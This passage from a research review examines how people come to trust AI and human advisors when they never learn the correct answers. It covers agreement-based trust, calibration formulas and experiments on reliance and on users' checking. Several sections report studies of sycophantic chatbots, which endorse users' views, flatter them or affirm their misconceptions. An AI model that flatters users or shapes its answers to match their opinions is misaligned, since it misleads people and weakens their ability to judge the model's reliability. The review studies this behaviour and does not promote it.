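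The accuracy rule and the agreement rule rate these advisors equally, but the confidence rule favours the bias-sharing advisor over the anti-bias one. The 23 people without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor highest and were influenced by it most. The 25 with feedback rated it lowest and preferred the anti-bias advisor, which makes sense because advice is most useful when a person is unsure. However, Pescetelli and Yeung calculated that the anti-bias advisor was only about 8% more informative.

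The evidence for the confidence rule is weaker than this reversal suggests. Without feedback, the bias-sharing advisor clearly beat only the neutral one, and its lead over the anti-bias advisor could be due to chance. Under the confidence rule, the neutral advisor should have beaten the anti-bias one, but it came last, though not by a reliable margin. Across the three experiments, the confidence rule predicted people's final confidence only slightly better than the agreement rule did. It is safer to conclude that people use agreement and that their confidence somewhat affects how they weigh it.

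Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated a large group of people who judge each other this way. They created two equally accurate populations with opposite leanings on a question with two answers. When the simulated people rarely learned the outcomes, they came to trust those who shared their leaning. The leanings persisted if people then chose whom to consult according to trust, but faded if they consulted others at random or learned the outcomes often enough. The researchers suggest that echo chambers can form this way even if everyone uses a rule that makes sense for one person.

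### Which advisor people choose

In real life, people also decide whom to ask. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 participants, who got to know two advisors and then chose which one to ask on each question. Some participants counted dots without feedback, and others judged when historical events had happened, with or without feedback.

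Without feedback, the dot counters chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time. In the history task, people chose the more accurate advisor 67% of the time with feedback and 45% of the time without it, a rate that can't be distinguished from chance.

The formula helps explain why the history task was so much harder. The dot counters were right 71% of the time on their own and had 60 questions with each advisor, while the history participants were right 59% of the time and had 15. When you are right only 59% of the time, an advisor's accuracy barely affects how often it agrees with you. The two history advisors, with accuracies of 80% and 59%, differed by only about 4 points in agreement, and reliably detecting that difference would take at least about 2,700 questions with each advisor.

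When the advisors differed mainly in how often they agreed with participants, people without feedback chose the more agreeable one 61% of the time in the dot task and 63% in the history task. People with feedback chose it 52% of the time in the history task.

*Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, raises the possibility that people simply prefer agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate, rather than inferring accuracy from it. That would explain why agreement still swayed people who had feedback in the dot experiment with shared mistakes.

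Jaquiery and Yeung also had people choose between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one. Without feedback, people chose the agreeable advisor 46% of the time in the dot task and 51% in a version of the history task, though some people nearly always chose one advisor and some the other. If they had simply counted agreements, they should have picked the agreeable advisor, which agreed with them 80% of the time in the dot task, compared with 63% for the accurate one. With feedback, people chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time.

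Jaquiery and Yeung don't have a firm explanation for the even split. They suggest that some people may care more about agreement and others about signs of accuracy. The agreeable advisor may also have aroused suspicion by agreeing just as readily when participants had little idea of the answer. The results are less gloomy than those of the simulated echo chambers, since many people did not prefer the agreeable advisor when an accurate one was available.

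### Why people learned about these advisors but not about the chatbot

Participants in the dot experiments could tell an advisor that was right 80% of the time from one that was right 60% of the time without feedback. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also had no feedback, but they followed an always-wrong chatbot as readily as an always-right one. These results are compatible because the students had almost no information from which to judge the chatbot's accuracy.

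The main reason is the balanced design, in which every advisor agreed with the student on exactly half of the first four questions. The agreement rule and the confidence rule would therefore both have estimated each advisor's accuracy at about 50%, whatever its record. Jones and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why their students didn't learn.

Students could have learned little from agreement even without this design. They answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own, so by the formula an always-right advisor would have agreed with them 49% of the time and an always-wrong one 51%. The puzzles often misled them even when they felt sure, so going by confidence would have helped only slightly. By contrast, most mistakes are random when someone counts dots in a sixth of a second.

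The number of questions matters too, but probably less. Four conversations are far fewer than 100 pieces of advice, but the chatbots were either always right or always wrong, a much bigger difference than 80% versus 60%. If the students had known physics as well as the dot counters could count dots, and nobody had balanced the questions, an always-right advisor would have agreed with about three of their four answers and an always-wrong one with about one, and many students might have noticed.

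Persuasion may have made things worse. A virtual advisor in the dot task said one sentence, while the chatbot argued its case and changed some students' minds. In the first four conversations of the experiment in which nobody saw the correct answers, the always-wrong model persuaded 53% of the students who had disagreed with it. Each student had already agreed with it before two of those conversations. So a typical student ended about three of the four conversations agreeing with it, assuming that those who already agreed didn't switch. If she judged it by her final answers instead of her initial ones, it would have seemed fairly reliable. Nobody has tested which answers people use to judge an advisor.

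But persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because the students who received only one-line hints didn't learn without feedback either. The form of the answers may also have mattered. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study of historical dates, an absurd year could reveal a poor advisor, but an answer to a two-option question is never absurd in that way.

Ordinary chatbot use falls between the two experiments. Nobody balances the questions, and a regular user may ask hundreds. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, so their own answers are often wrong and the model's agreement is weak evidence that it is right. When they do have an opinion, it may come from the same popular sources the model learned from. In that case the model's agreement would be even weaker evidence, but it would still raise their trust.

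A user can learn much more about an advisor's accuracy by asking questions she already knows the answer to. Jones and colleagues included a few very easy questions to check that participants were paying attention, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and nearly everyone got them right. If even one of the conversations had been about a question like that, the always-wrong advisor would have had to argue for an answer the student knew was false. But this method shows only how good a chatbot is on subjects the user knows. The birdwatcher's app may correctly identify every robin and blackbird she tests it on and still be unreliable at telling a willow warbler from a chiffchaff.

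## Three equally accurate models that agreed with people to different degrees

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors were photographs with recorded voices. Lu and Yin ran three experiments to find out whether people also judge a machine-learning model by how often it agrees with them. Participants recruited online read 22 facts about someone at a speed-dating event and that person's date, such as how attractive the person had found the date. They predicted whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and then made a second prediction.

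### Three ways to get 14 out of 20

To control how often each model agreed with people, Lu and Yin had to know in advance what people would predict. They gave 214 of these cases to 315 other people and picked 20 on which people felt sure and at least 80% made the same prediction. The majority was right on 14 of the 20.

They then made up the predictions of three models. One matched the majority on every question and so got 14 right. They made the other two by changing predictions in pairs. Whenever they made a model contradict a correct majority answer, they also made it contradict a wrong one, so its score stayed at 14. All three models were therefore right 70% of the time.

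| Model | Agreed with the majority's 14 correct answers | Agreed with the majority's 6 wrong answers | Total agreement | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 40% | 14 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 70% | 14 |
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 100% | 14 |

The 301 participants in the first experiment each worked with one of these models and never saw the correct answers. Since few people always answer as the majority does, the models actually agreed with their own users 45%, 67% and 90% of the time.

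Everyone then answered ten more questions, of a kind that people tend to feel unsure about. The three models made identical predictions on these, seven of them right, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20 questions. Lu and Yin measured reliance by how often people switched to the model's answer (the switch fraction). People who had worked with the high-agreement model switched more often than those who had worked with the low-agreement one, by 0.49 standard deviations. This means the average person in the high-agreement group switched more often than about 69% of the low-agreement group. The medium group fell in between.

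On the three later questions that the models got wrong, people whose model had agreed with them more often earlier were more likely to finish with the wrong answer. They also guessed that their model was more accurate, and rated it as more competent, more reliable and easier to understand. Every model was right 70% of the time, so at most one of the three groups can have guessed its model's accuracy correctly on average.

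### A perfect model would have looked worse

The participants' reasoning may have been sound. Someone who believed she was right 90% of the time and put the three agreement rates into the birdwatcher's formula would estimate the models' accuracy at about 38%, 75% and 100%. Her mistake would be overestimating her own accuracy. She felt sure of her answers, but people who answered as she did were right on only 14 of the 20.

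The majority got six of the 20 questions wrong, so a model that answered all 20 correctly would have agreed with the majority on 14. Anyone judging by agreement would have rated that model below the one that repeated all six mistakes.

The low-agreement model was also the most useful of the three. The majority was right on all eight answers the model agreed with, and all six of the majority's mistakes were among the 12 answers it contradicted. A user couldn't have told which of those 12 were wrong, since half were right, but she would have known which answers to recheck. The high-agreement model wouldn't have helped her do this, because it agreed with her good and bad answers alike.

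Lu and Yin warn that people will rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could make up for those biases. They suggest building models that agree with people on the questions where people are sure and right, for example by using experts' knowledge, so that users don't dismiss the models. That requires someone who knows the outcomes, but the participants felt sure about all 20 questions and could not tell the 14 from the six.

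### One score for the whole set

In the second experiment, 466 people answered the same 20 questions and then saw the model's overall accuracy on them, which was either 50% or 80%. The model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the questions, and Lu and Yin tested all four combinations.

People now relied more on the accurate models, by about 0.32 standard deviations on the switch fraction. Agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among people whose model scored 80%, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to rely on it slightly less, although that could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that an accurate model that keeps disagreeing with people makes them doubt themselves.

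A person can learn something about her own accuracy from a model's overall score if she remembers how often she disagreed with it. Suppose a participant disagreed with the model on 10 of the 20 questions and then learns that it got 16 right. The model was wrong on only four questions, so she was right on at most four of their disagreements and at most 14 questions overall. If she had disagreed with it on only four questions, she might have got all 20 right.

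People whose model had scored 80% rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable if it had agreed with them more, even though they didn't follow it more.

The evidence that agreement stopped mattering is weaker than the evidence that accuracy mattered. The agreement rates in this experiment were only 30 points apart. In the first experiment, the extremes were 60 points apart, and the medium group didn't clearly differ from either of them. Every participant in this experiment also saw a score, so the only comparison with people who saw no score is between two separate experiments.

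### How sure people felt when the model disagreed

By Pescetelli and Yeung's confidence rule, agreement and disagreement should both affect trust most when people feel sure. Lu and Yin tested this with 402 people who received no feedback. Each of their models agreed with the majority on eight of 12 questions, contradicted it on four, and was right on ten. The models differed in whether people felt sure or unsure about most of the questions where they agreed with the model, and about those where they disagreed.

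The prediction held only in part. When a model agreed with people mostly on questions they felt sure about, they relied on it less (by about 0.27 standard deviations) if it also contradicted their confident answers. When it agreed with them mostly on questions they felt unsure about, whether it contradicted confident or hesitant answers made no detectable difference to their reliance.

People's estimates suggest a reason. Those who had felt unsure for most of the session rated both the model's accuracy and their own lower, and reliance seemed to depend on the gap between the two. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of themselves won't be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. The tenant might shrug off a chatbot's mistake about the one clause of her lease she knows well, because she is unsure about the rest.

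This experiment provides the weakest evidence of the three. The groups differed in how often they actually agreed with their models, so Lu and Yin restricted the analysis to the 308 people who had agreed on at most eight questions. Selecting people by their behavior during the experiment weakens the protection that random assignment offers.

### Agreement that raised confidence more than reliance

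A later study found much less effect on reliance. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. They built two real models that were each right 66% of the time but gave opposite predictions on the hard cases. After a participant answered, the software chose which model's prediction to show so that the advice agreed with her on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Only some participants saw whether each defendant had been rearrested. All participants then judged 15 more cases with advice from a single model and without seeing outcomes.

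How often the model had agreed with people barely changed how much they relied on it in those later cases. Without feedback, people whose model had agreed with them five times switched to its answer somewhat more often than people whose model had agreed once, but nine agreements brought no further increase. Their confidence in their own predictions did rise, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale from one agreement to five, and by perhaps another 0.17 from five to nine. Among people who saw the outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

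That extra confidence had little basis, since participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a popular chatbot. People had to discover a hidden rule, and talking to the chatbot in its default form made them more confident but no closer to finding it.

Fogliato and colleagues think people may not treat algorithms as they treat other people. But their results may differ from Lu and Yin's simply because they varied agreement only on hard cases. People who judge an advisor by agreement should give little weight to its agreement with their guesses. They could also easily have missed a modest effect, because after they removed 369 people who failed attention checks, 493 remained across 18 groups, or about 27 in each.

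### Chatbots that adapt to the user's opinion

The models in these studies made predictions without access to the user's opinion. A chatbot often receives that opinion before it answers, and may adjust its answer to fit. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. If a chatbot would agree with a user whether she was right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence that she is right.

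People still trust such chatbots more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people who used the endorsing chatbot rated both its ability and its integrity 6 to 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

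Part of this gap may be annoyance at criticism, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly agreeable or very agreeable, and left a fourth unmodified for comparison. Like Lu and Yin's models, the four were equally accurate in one sense, since all scored 53 to 54% on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the unmodified one 60% and the very agreeable one 9%.

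Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four chatbots. They trusted the objective version less than the unmodified one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5) and rated it less respectful than the other three. They trusted the agreeable versions no more than the unmodified one, which may be because the unmodified one was already agreeable. On three tests of whether a model sides with a user's stated opinion, it did so 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

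Naveed and Fain couldn't separate agreement from tone, and tone does seem to matter. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied both. Adopting the user's opinion raised trust in a chatbot with a neutral manner, but when the chatbot also complimented the user, agreeing made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. Similarly, in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement raised people's belief in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like. Users may discount agreement that looks like flattery, which would make plainly worded agreement more misleading.

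Agreement doesn't always raise ratings, but it can keep users from noticing poor advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students repaired faulty machine-learning programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the endorsing one. They rated the two as equally reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. They could see their programs' scores, but these gave them only overall feedback on the advice.

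These experiments extend only half of Lu and Yin's result to chatbots. People do think more highly of a chatbot that agrees with them, at least compared with one that contradicts them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) likewise found that people rated a model that shared their opinions as more competent and generally trusted it more.

There is much less evidence that people go on to follow an agreeable chatbot on other questions, the outcome Lu and Yin measured. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Jones and colleagues measured later reliance, but every advisor in their study agreed with people equally often, so they couldn't test how more agreement would affect it. A direct test would use equally accurate chatbots that agree with people to different degrees,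 and count how often people adopt their answers to new questions.

### Questions with no correct answer

When someone asks an advisor whether to take a promotion or keep more time for her children, no outcome will ever show which answer was correct. Her trust in the advisor can't be calibrated in the usual sense, because there is no accuracy to match it to. She can still agree or disagree with the recommendation, and separately with the reasons for it.

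Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. A questionnaire measured what 121 people valued, and each person then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. For someone who puts family first, the replies to the promotion dilemma might be:

- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children. This matches her values in both recommendation and reasons.
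- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later. Only the recommendation matches.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for them in the long run. Only the reasons match.

When asked which advisor they would consult on a similar decision, people chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and the recommendation 31%, and the one that matched only the recommendation 29%. That looks like the opposite of Lu and Yin's finding, since the most popular advisor recommended against the option that fit people's values. Park and colleagues suggest that people want to hear an alternative as long as it is based on what they care about.

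However, the researchers set up the advisors using preferences inferred from the questionnaire, not people's own decisions. A parent who puts family first may still want the promotion, and for her the favourite advisor was the one that agreed with her. Also, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people had already acted and the chatbot was in effect judging them. People may welcome disagreement about a choice they still have to make more readily than criticism of one they have already made.

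The preference weakened when people chose an advisor for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what it would say. Choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only people's reasons to the one that matched on both counts, and no advisor was clearly ahead. People rejected all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

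## Wrong answers that go unnoticed in everyday use

In the experiments on agreement, people could compare the advice with their own answer. But people often ask a chatbot about things on which they have no opinion, and without the chatbot many would say that they don't know. Noticing this is useful because it tells them they still have something to look up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

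### Six questions about films

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers counted blanks, "I don't know" and random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

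Some participants had no help, and others had advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. The researchers asked about details that rarely appear in online text, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people could put each question to the live model, which failed to reply about 10% of the time. From the second experiment on, the advice was one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. Participants chose whether to see it, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

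The table shows the share of the six questions that people declined to answer and the share they got right. Marcoccia and colleagues numbered the first two experiments 1a and 1b.

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
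| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got about a third as many answers right as they did without it. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the model's wrong one.

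Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI advice, their confidence averaged 30, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With AI advice, it averaged 76, but they got only 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and the procedure never showed them the correct answers. A confidence of 76 is reasonable for someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time. That expectation was plausible. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a reasonable habit can fail with a bad tool than that people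 were careless.

They also leave open whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. If so, most of the answers people gain will be correct, and the harm will come from the few that are wrong.

### What paying for accuracy changed

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under that rule, answering earns money on average only if participants are more likely to be right than wrong.

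Paid participants asked for advice a little less often. In experiment 2, they asked 4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4 without payment. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, they asked 4.5 times, compared with 5.3. Paid participants with AI also answered correctly more often, by five to seven percentage points. Since the advice was the same with or without payment, they must have rejected more of it. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also made people with AI about six percentage points more likely to decline.

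These gains were small next to the effect of the AI. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, declining every question would have lost them nothing, but their results work out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with a basic fee of £0.30 for taking part. Paid participants without AI got 32% wrong and lost about 3 cents.

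Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can use their own judgement when they have a reason to, and that AI affects how willing they are to use it. The researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the advice looked the answers up elsewhere, so the experiments can't show how those people decided to reject it.

### Counting unnoticed errors as right answers

A user who knows she doesn't have the answer may look it up, but one who is 76% sure of a wrong answer will probably move on without finding out that it was wrong. Under the counting method, an answer she never checks should not change her trust. But people sometimes fill in missing outcomes with guesses, as a doctor may do with patients she never followed up. With a chatbot, it is easy to guess that an answer was right because it caused no trouble.

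The result depends on the detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user notices to be wrong. If she counts all its other answers as right, then:

perceived accuracy = 1 − (1 − accuracy) × detection rate

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user notices a quarter of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 20 are wrong and she notices five, so the chatbot looks 95% accurate to her. If her initial belief about its accuracy was Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 80%, those answers update it to Beta(103,7), which has a mean of 94%. Her estimate is less accurate than before, and she is more confident in it.

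Now suppose she gets busy and checks half as often. She notices only 12.5% of the errors, so the chatbot looks 97.5% accurate. It would look the same if she had kept checking as often as before and its real accuracy had risen to 90%. Either way, she notices fewer mistakes than she used to, and she may well conclude that the company has improved the chatbot.

A user who notices fewer errors can tell whether the chatbot has improved or she is checking less if she also counts her checks. Suppose she finds errors only by checking, and a check always shows whether an answer is right. At first she checks 25 of every 100 answers and finds five errors, or one error per five checks. If she then halves her checking, she finds half as many errors, but still one per five checks. If the chatbot's error rate had halved instead, she would find one per ten checks. She can therefore judge its accuracy from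 errors per check but not from errors per answer. However, hardly anyone keeps such a tally, and it works only if she picks answers to check at random rather than checking the ones that look odd.

The same formula shows why people can judge one system's accuracy so differently. Suppose an expert notices 60% of the system's errors on some subject and a novice notices 10%. If the system is right 80% of the time, it will look 88% accurate to the expert and 98% accurate to the novice.

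### How trust might reduce checking

So far the user checked less because she was busy. She might also check less because she trusts the chatbot more, and Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds a mathematical model on that assumption. In his model, people judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant's verdict to help them. Their estimate of the assistant is:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts that proved right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen)

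Here κ is the number of verdicts that the stated accuracy counts as. This is equivalent to the counting method. For example, a user who hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and gives that figure the weight of ten verdicts, starts at Beta(8,2). She is then less likely to check the evidence herself if she thinks the assistant is more reliable or if checking takes more effort, and more likely to check if she is more confident in her own ability.

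Trattner simulated people who each judged 24 claims with an AI assistant over three weekly sessions. They checked 16% of the claims when the assistant was always right and they had heard that it was. They checked 40% when they had heard that it sometimes erred, although it never did, and 57% when it erred at the rate they had heard. They checked every claim when the task was impossible without checking. These percentages follow from his assumptions and chosen parameter values, so they aren't evidence about real people.

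His simulated people also read a correct explanation after every claim, so they always learn whether the verdict was right, and over-trust can't build up. It can build up if nobody tells them and they count unnoticed errors as right answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong and a user asks it 100 questions a month. Each month she expects as many errors as she found the month before, and she checks that many answers. In the first month she expects 20 errors, so she checks 20 answers and finds about four. The next month she checks four and finds one or none. By the third month she has almost stopped checking, though the chatbot still gets 20 in 100 wrong.

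A user's checking would last only if she checked at least five answers for every error she expected. With a chatbot that gets 5% of questions wrong, she would need to check 20 for each expected error. People will therefore find it harder to keep checking a more accurate system, although they also lose less when they stop.

All this depends on whether trust reduces checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots day to day, notes that earlier research on trust and reliance had not tested this directly in open-ended chatbot use. The paper suggests that checking may instead be a routine people follow whatever they think of the chatbot. If so, someone who always opens the links under an answer would keep doing so however much she came to trust the chatbot, and the downward spiral wouldn't start.

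The detection rate can also fall because people get worse at recognising errors when they do look. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Discussing the items with a chatbot made them about 21% more accurate at the time. But by week 4, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, with most of the loss on fake items. As Trattner notes, the study had no comparison group, so harder items or boredom might explain some of the drop.

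*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, cites a similar result from medicine. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began routinely using an AI detection system and 22.4% of the time afterwards. That study was also observational, so it can't establish what caused the drop.

### 160 faces and no answers

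*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) comes close to directly testing whether trust drifts without feedback. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the unknown way an AI arrives at its advice. The researchers showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the chance that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate before moving on to the next face. They did not learn anyone's real age during the task.

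The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' own estimates were on the right side 62% of the time, and their revised estimates 66%. They left their estimate unchanged in 79% of rounds, so they made much less use of the AI than they could have. Over the 160 rounds, the researchers found no statistically significant trend in accuracy and no sign of change in how far people moved towards the advice.

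At the end, participants who had received no information about the AI guessed that it had been right 67% of the time, and those who had seen the true figure guessed 68%. Both guesses were too low. If people had noticed few errors and counted everything else as right, they would have guessed close to 100%.

This is probably because participants judged every face themselves before they saw the advice. The formula leaves out false alarms, which are right answers that the user takes for mistakes. If participants had counted every disagreement as the AI's mistake, and their errors were unrelated to its own, the AI would have seemed right only about 56% of the time. Their guesses were between the two extremes. Kovach and colleagues asked for these guesses only once, so the experiment can't show whether they changed along the way.

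### Whether trust rises or only fails to fall

The evidence shows trust persisting, not rising, when people get no feedback. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and, without feedback, continued to do so. The people who judged faces used the AI too little throughout. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people came to follow the model slightly less. These experiments all lasted a single session, though, and a change too slow to notice in an hour could still matter over a year.

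Several studies report rising trust, but their participants could judge part of the AI's work for themselves. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write a short essay with GPT-4.1 and rate their trust in it from 1 to 7 before each new request. Trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn, or about half a point over the average person's fewer than five turns. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of where they started, while 15.6% ended at least two points higher and 1% at least two points lower.

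Those whose trust rose had started lower, at 4.0 on average against 6.0 for the stable group. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a person who starts at 6 has no room to rise by two points. Writers also get some feedback from reading a paragraph and seeing whether they like it, but they can't tell from that whether a quoted statistic is real. Their belief that they could write the essay alone fell by about as much per turn as their trust rose. In Trattner's model, that loss of confidence would also make them check less.

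*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studied people planning tasks with a language model. Their trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, and they often checked intermediate results early on but did so less in the second half. Rising trust and less checking may have reinforced each other, but there are simpler explanations. The first rating was about language models in general, while the later one was about the system they were using. Participants also checked less as they hurried to finish, and tired people will skip checks whether or not they trust the software.

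Trust can also fall with use. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on telling lay users about a model's limitations, trust declined over 15 successive items. Item order no longer explained the decline once the analysis accounted for what each group had seen about the model.

### Following users for weeks and months

To see whether over-trust builds up, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and measure their trust, how much they check and how many errors they miss. The longer studies so far each seem to measure only some of these.

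Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. Trust rose on average. Mistakes in code are often noticeable, and the students said that seeing correct code had raised their trust and seeing incorrect suggestions had lowered it. After the project, they stressed that a competent programmer needs to check Copilot's work. The students seem to have learned from outcomes, so the study provides little evidence about users who never see whether the AI was right.

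According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve fewer actions in advance may catch as many errors by interrupting, or they may miss more, and these figures don't show which. Users who never came to trust the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

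In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less sure that they could verify answers, particularly to hard problems. On the hardest of four maths problems, people overestimated their accuracy by 35 percentage points. The surveys are weak evidence of a trend, because only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three waves, they weren't all the same people, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

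If unnoticed errors do push trust upwards, the effect should be strongest among people who notice the fewest errors. Consistent with this, the review of AI and skills mentions that less skilled workers' trust in AI agents rose more after they had used them. The review raises the untested possibility that trust grows fastest where it is least calibrated. But less skilled workers may also have better reason to trust AI. When a company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, the least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled became only a little faster and their work got slightly worse.

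People also seem to decide what to check based on what is at stake and how much time they have. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of 192 users, people often verified answers that mattered to them at work or in private, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions unchecked. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. People who expected the tool to save them more time were more willing to accept its output unchecked.

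Checking only some answers is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves most everyday errors uncounted, and users can't say how many they missed. Researchers could measure directly how often people catch errors by planting a few known ones in a chatbot's answers over several months, with volunteers' consent. They could then see whether each person caught fewer as their trust rose.

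## Doctors judging AI advice in and outside their specialty

Users who know more about a subject tend to notice more of an advisor's errors, so an expert might be able to judge an advisor without outcome feedback. Doctors are a good test of this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel et al., 2026) cites research showing that doctors often never learn whether their diagnoses were right. Many doctors also work partly outside their specialty. Emergency doctors, for example, often read chest X-rays, with much less training in reading them than radiologists have.

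### Eight chest X-rays and two wrong diagnoses

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor looked at the chest X-rays of eight patients, read a short history of each, and saw a suggested diagnosis with the findings that supported it. Six of the diagnoses were right and two, chosen at random for each doctor, were wrong. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as performing as well as experts in the field, but human experts had in fact written all the advice. Gaube and colleagues don't mention telling the doctors the correct diagnoses between cases, so the doctors had only their own knowledge to go by.

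The doctors rated the advice on a seven-point scale, including how useful it was and how much they trusted its source. Radiologists rated the wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than the right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses.

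The table shows how the doctors responded to the advice. The last four rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected neither wrong diagnosis | 28% | 42% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses rejected | 50% | 38% |
| Share of right diagnoses rejected | 10% | 25% |
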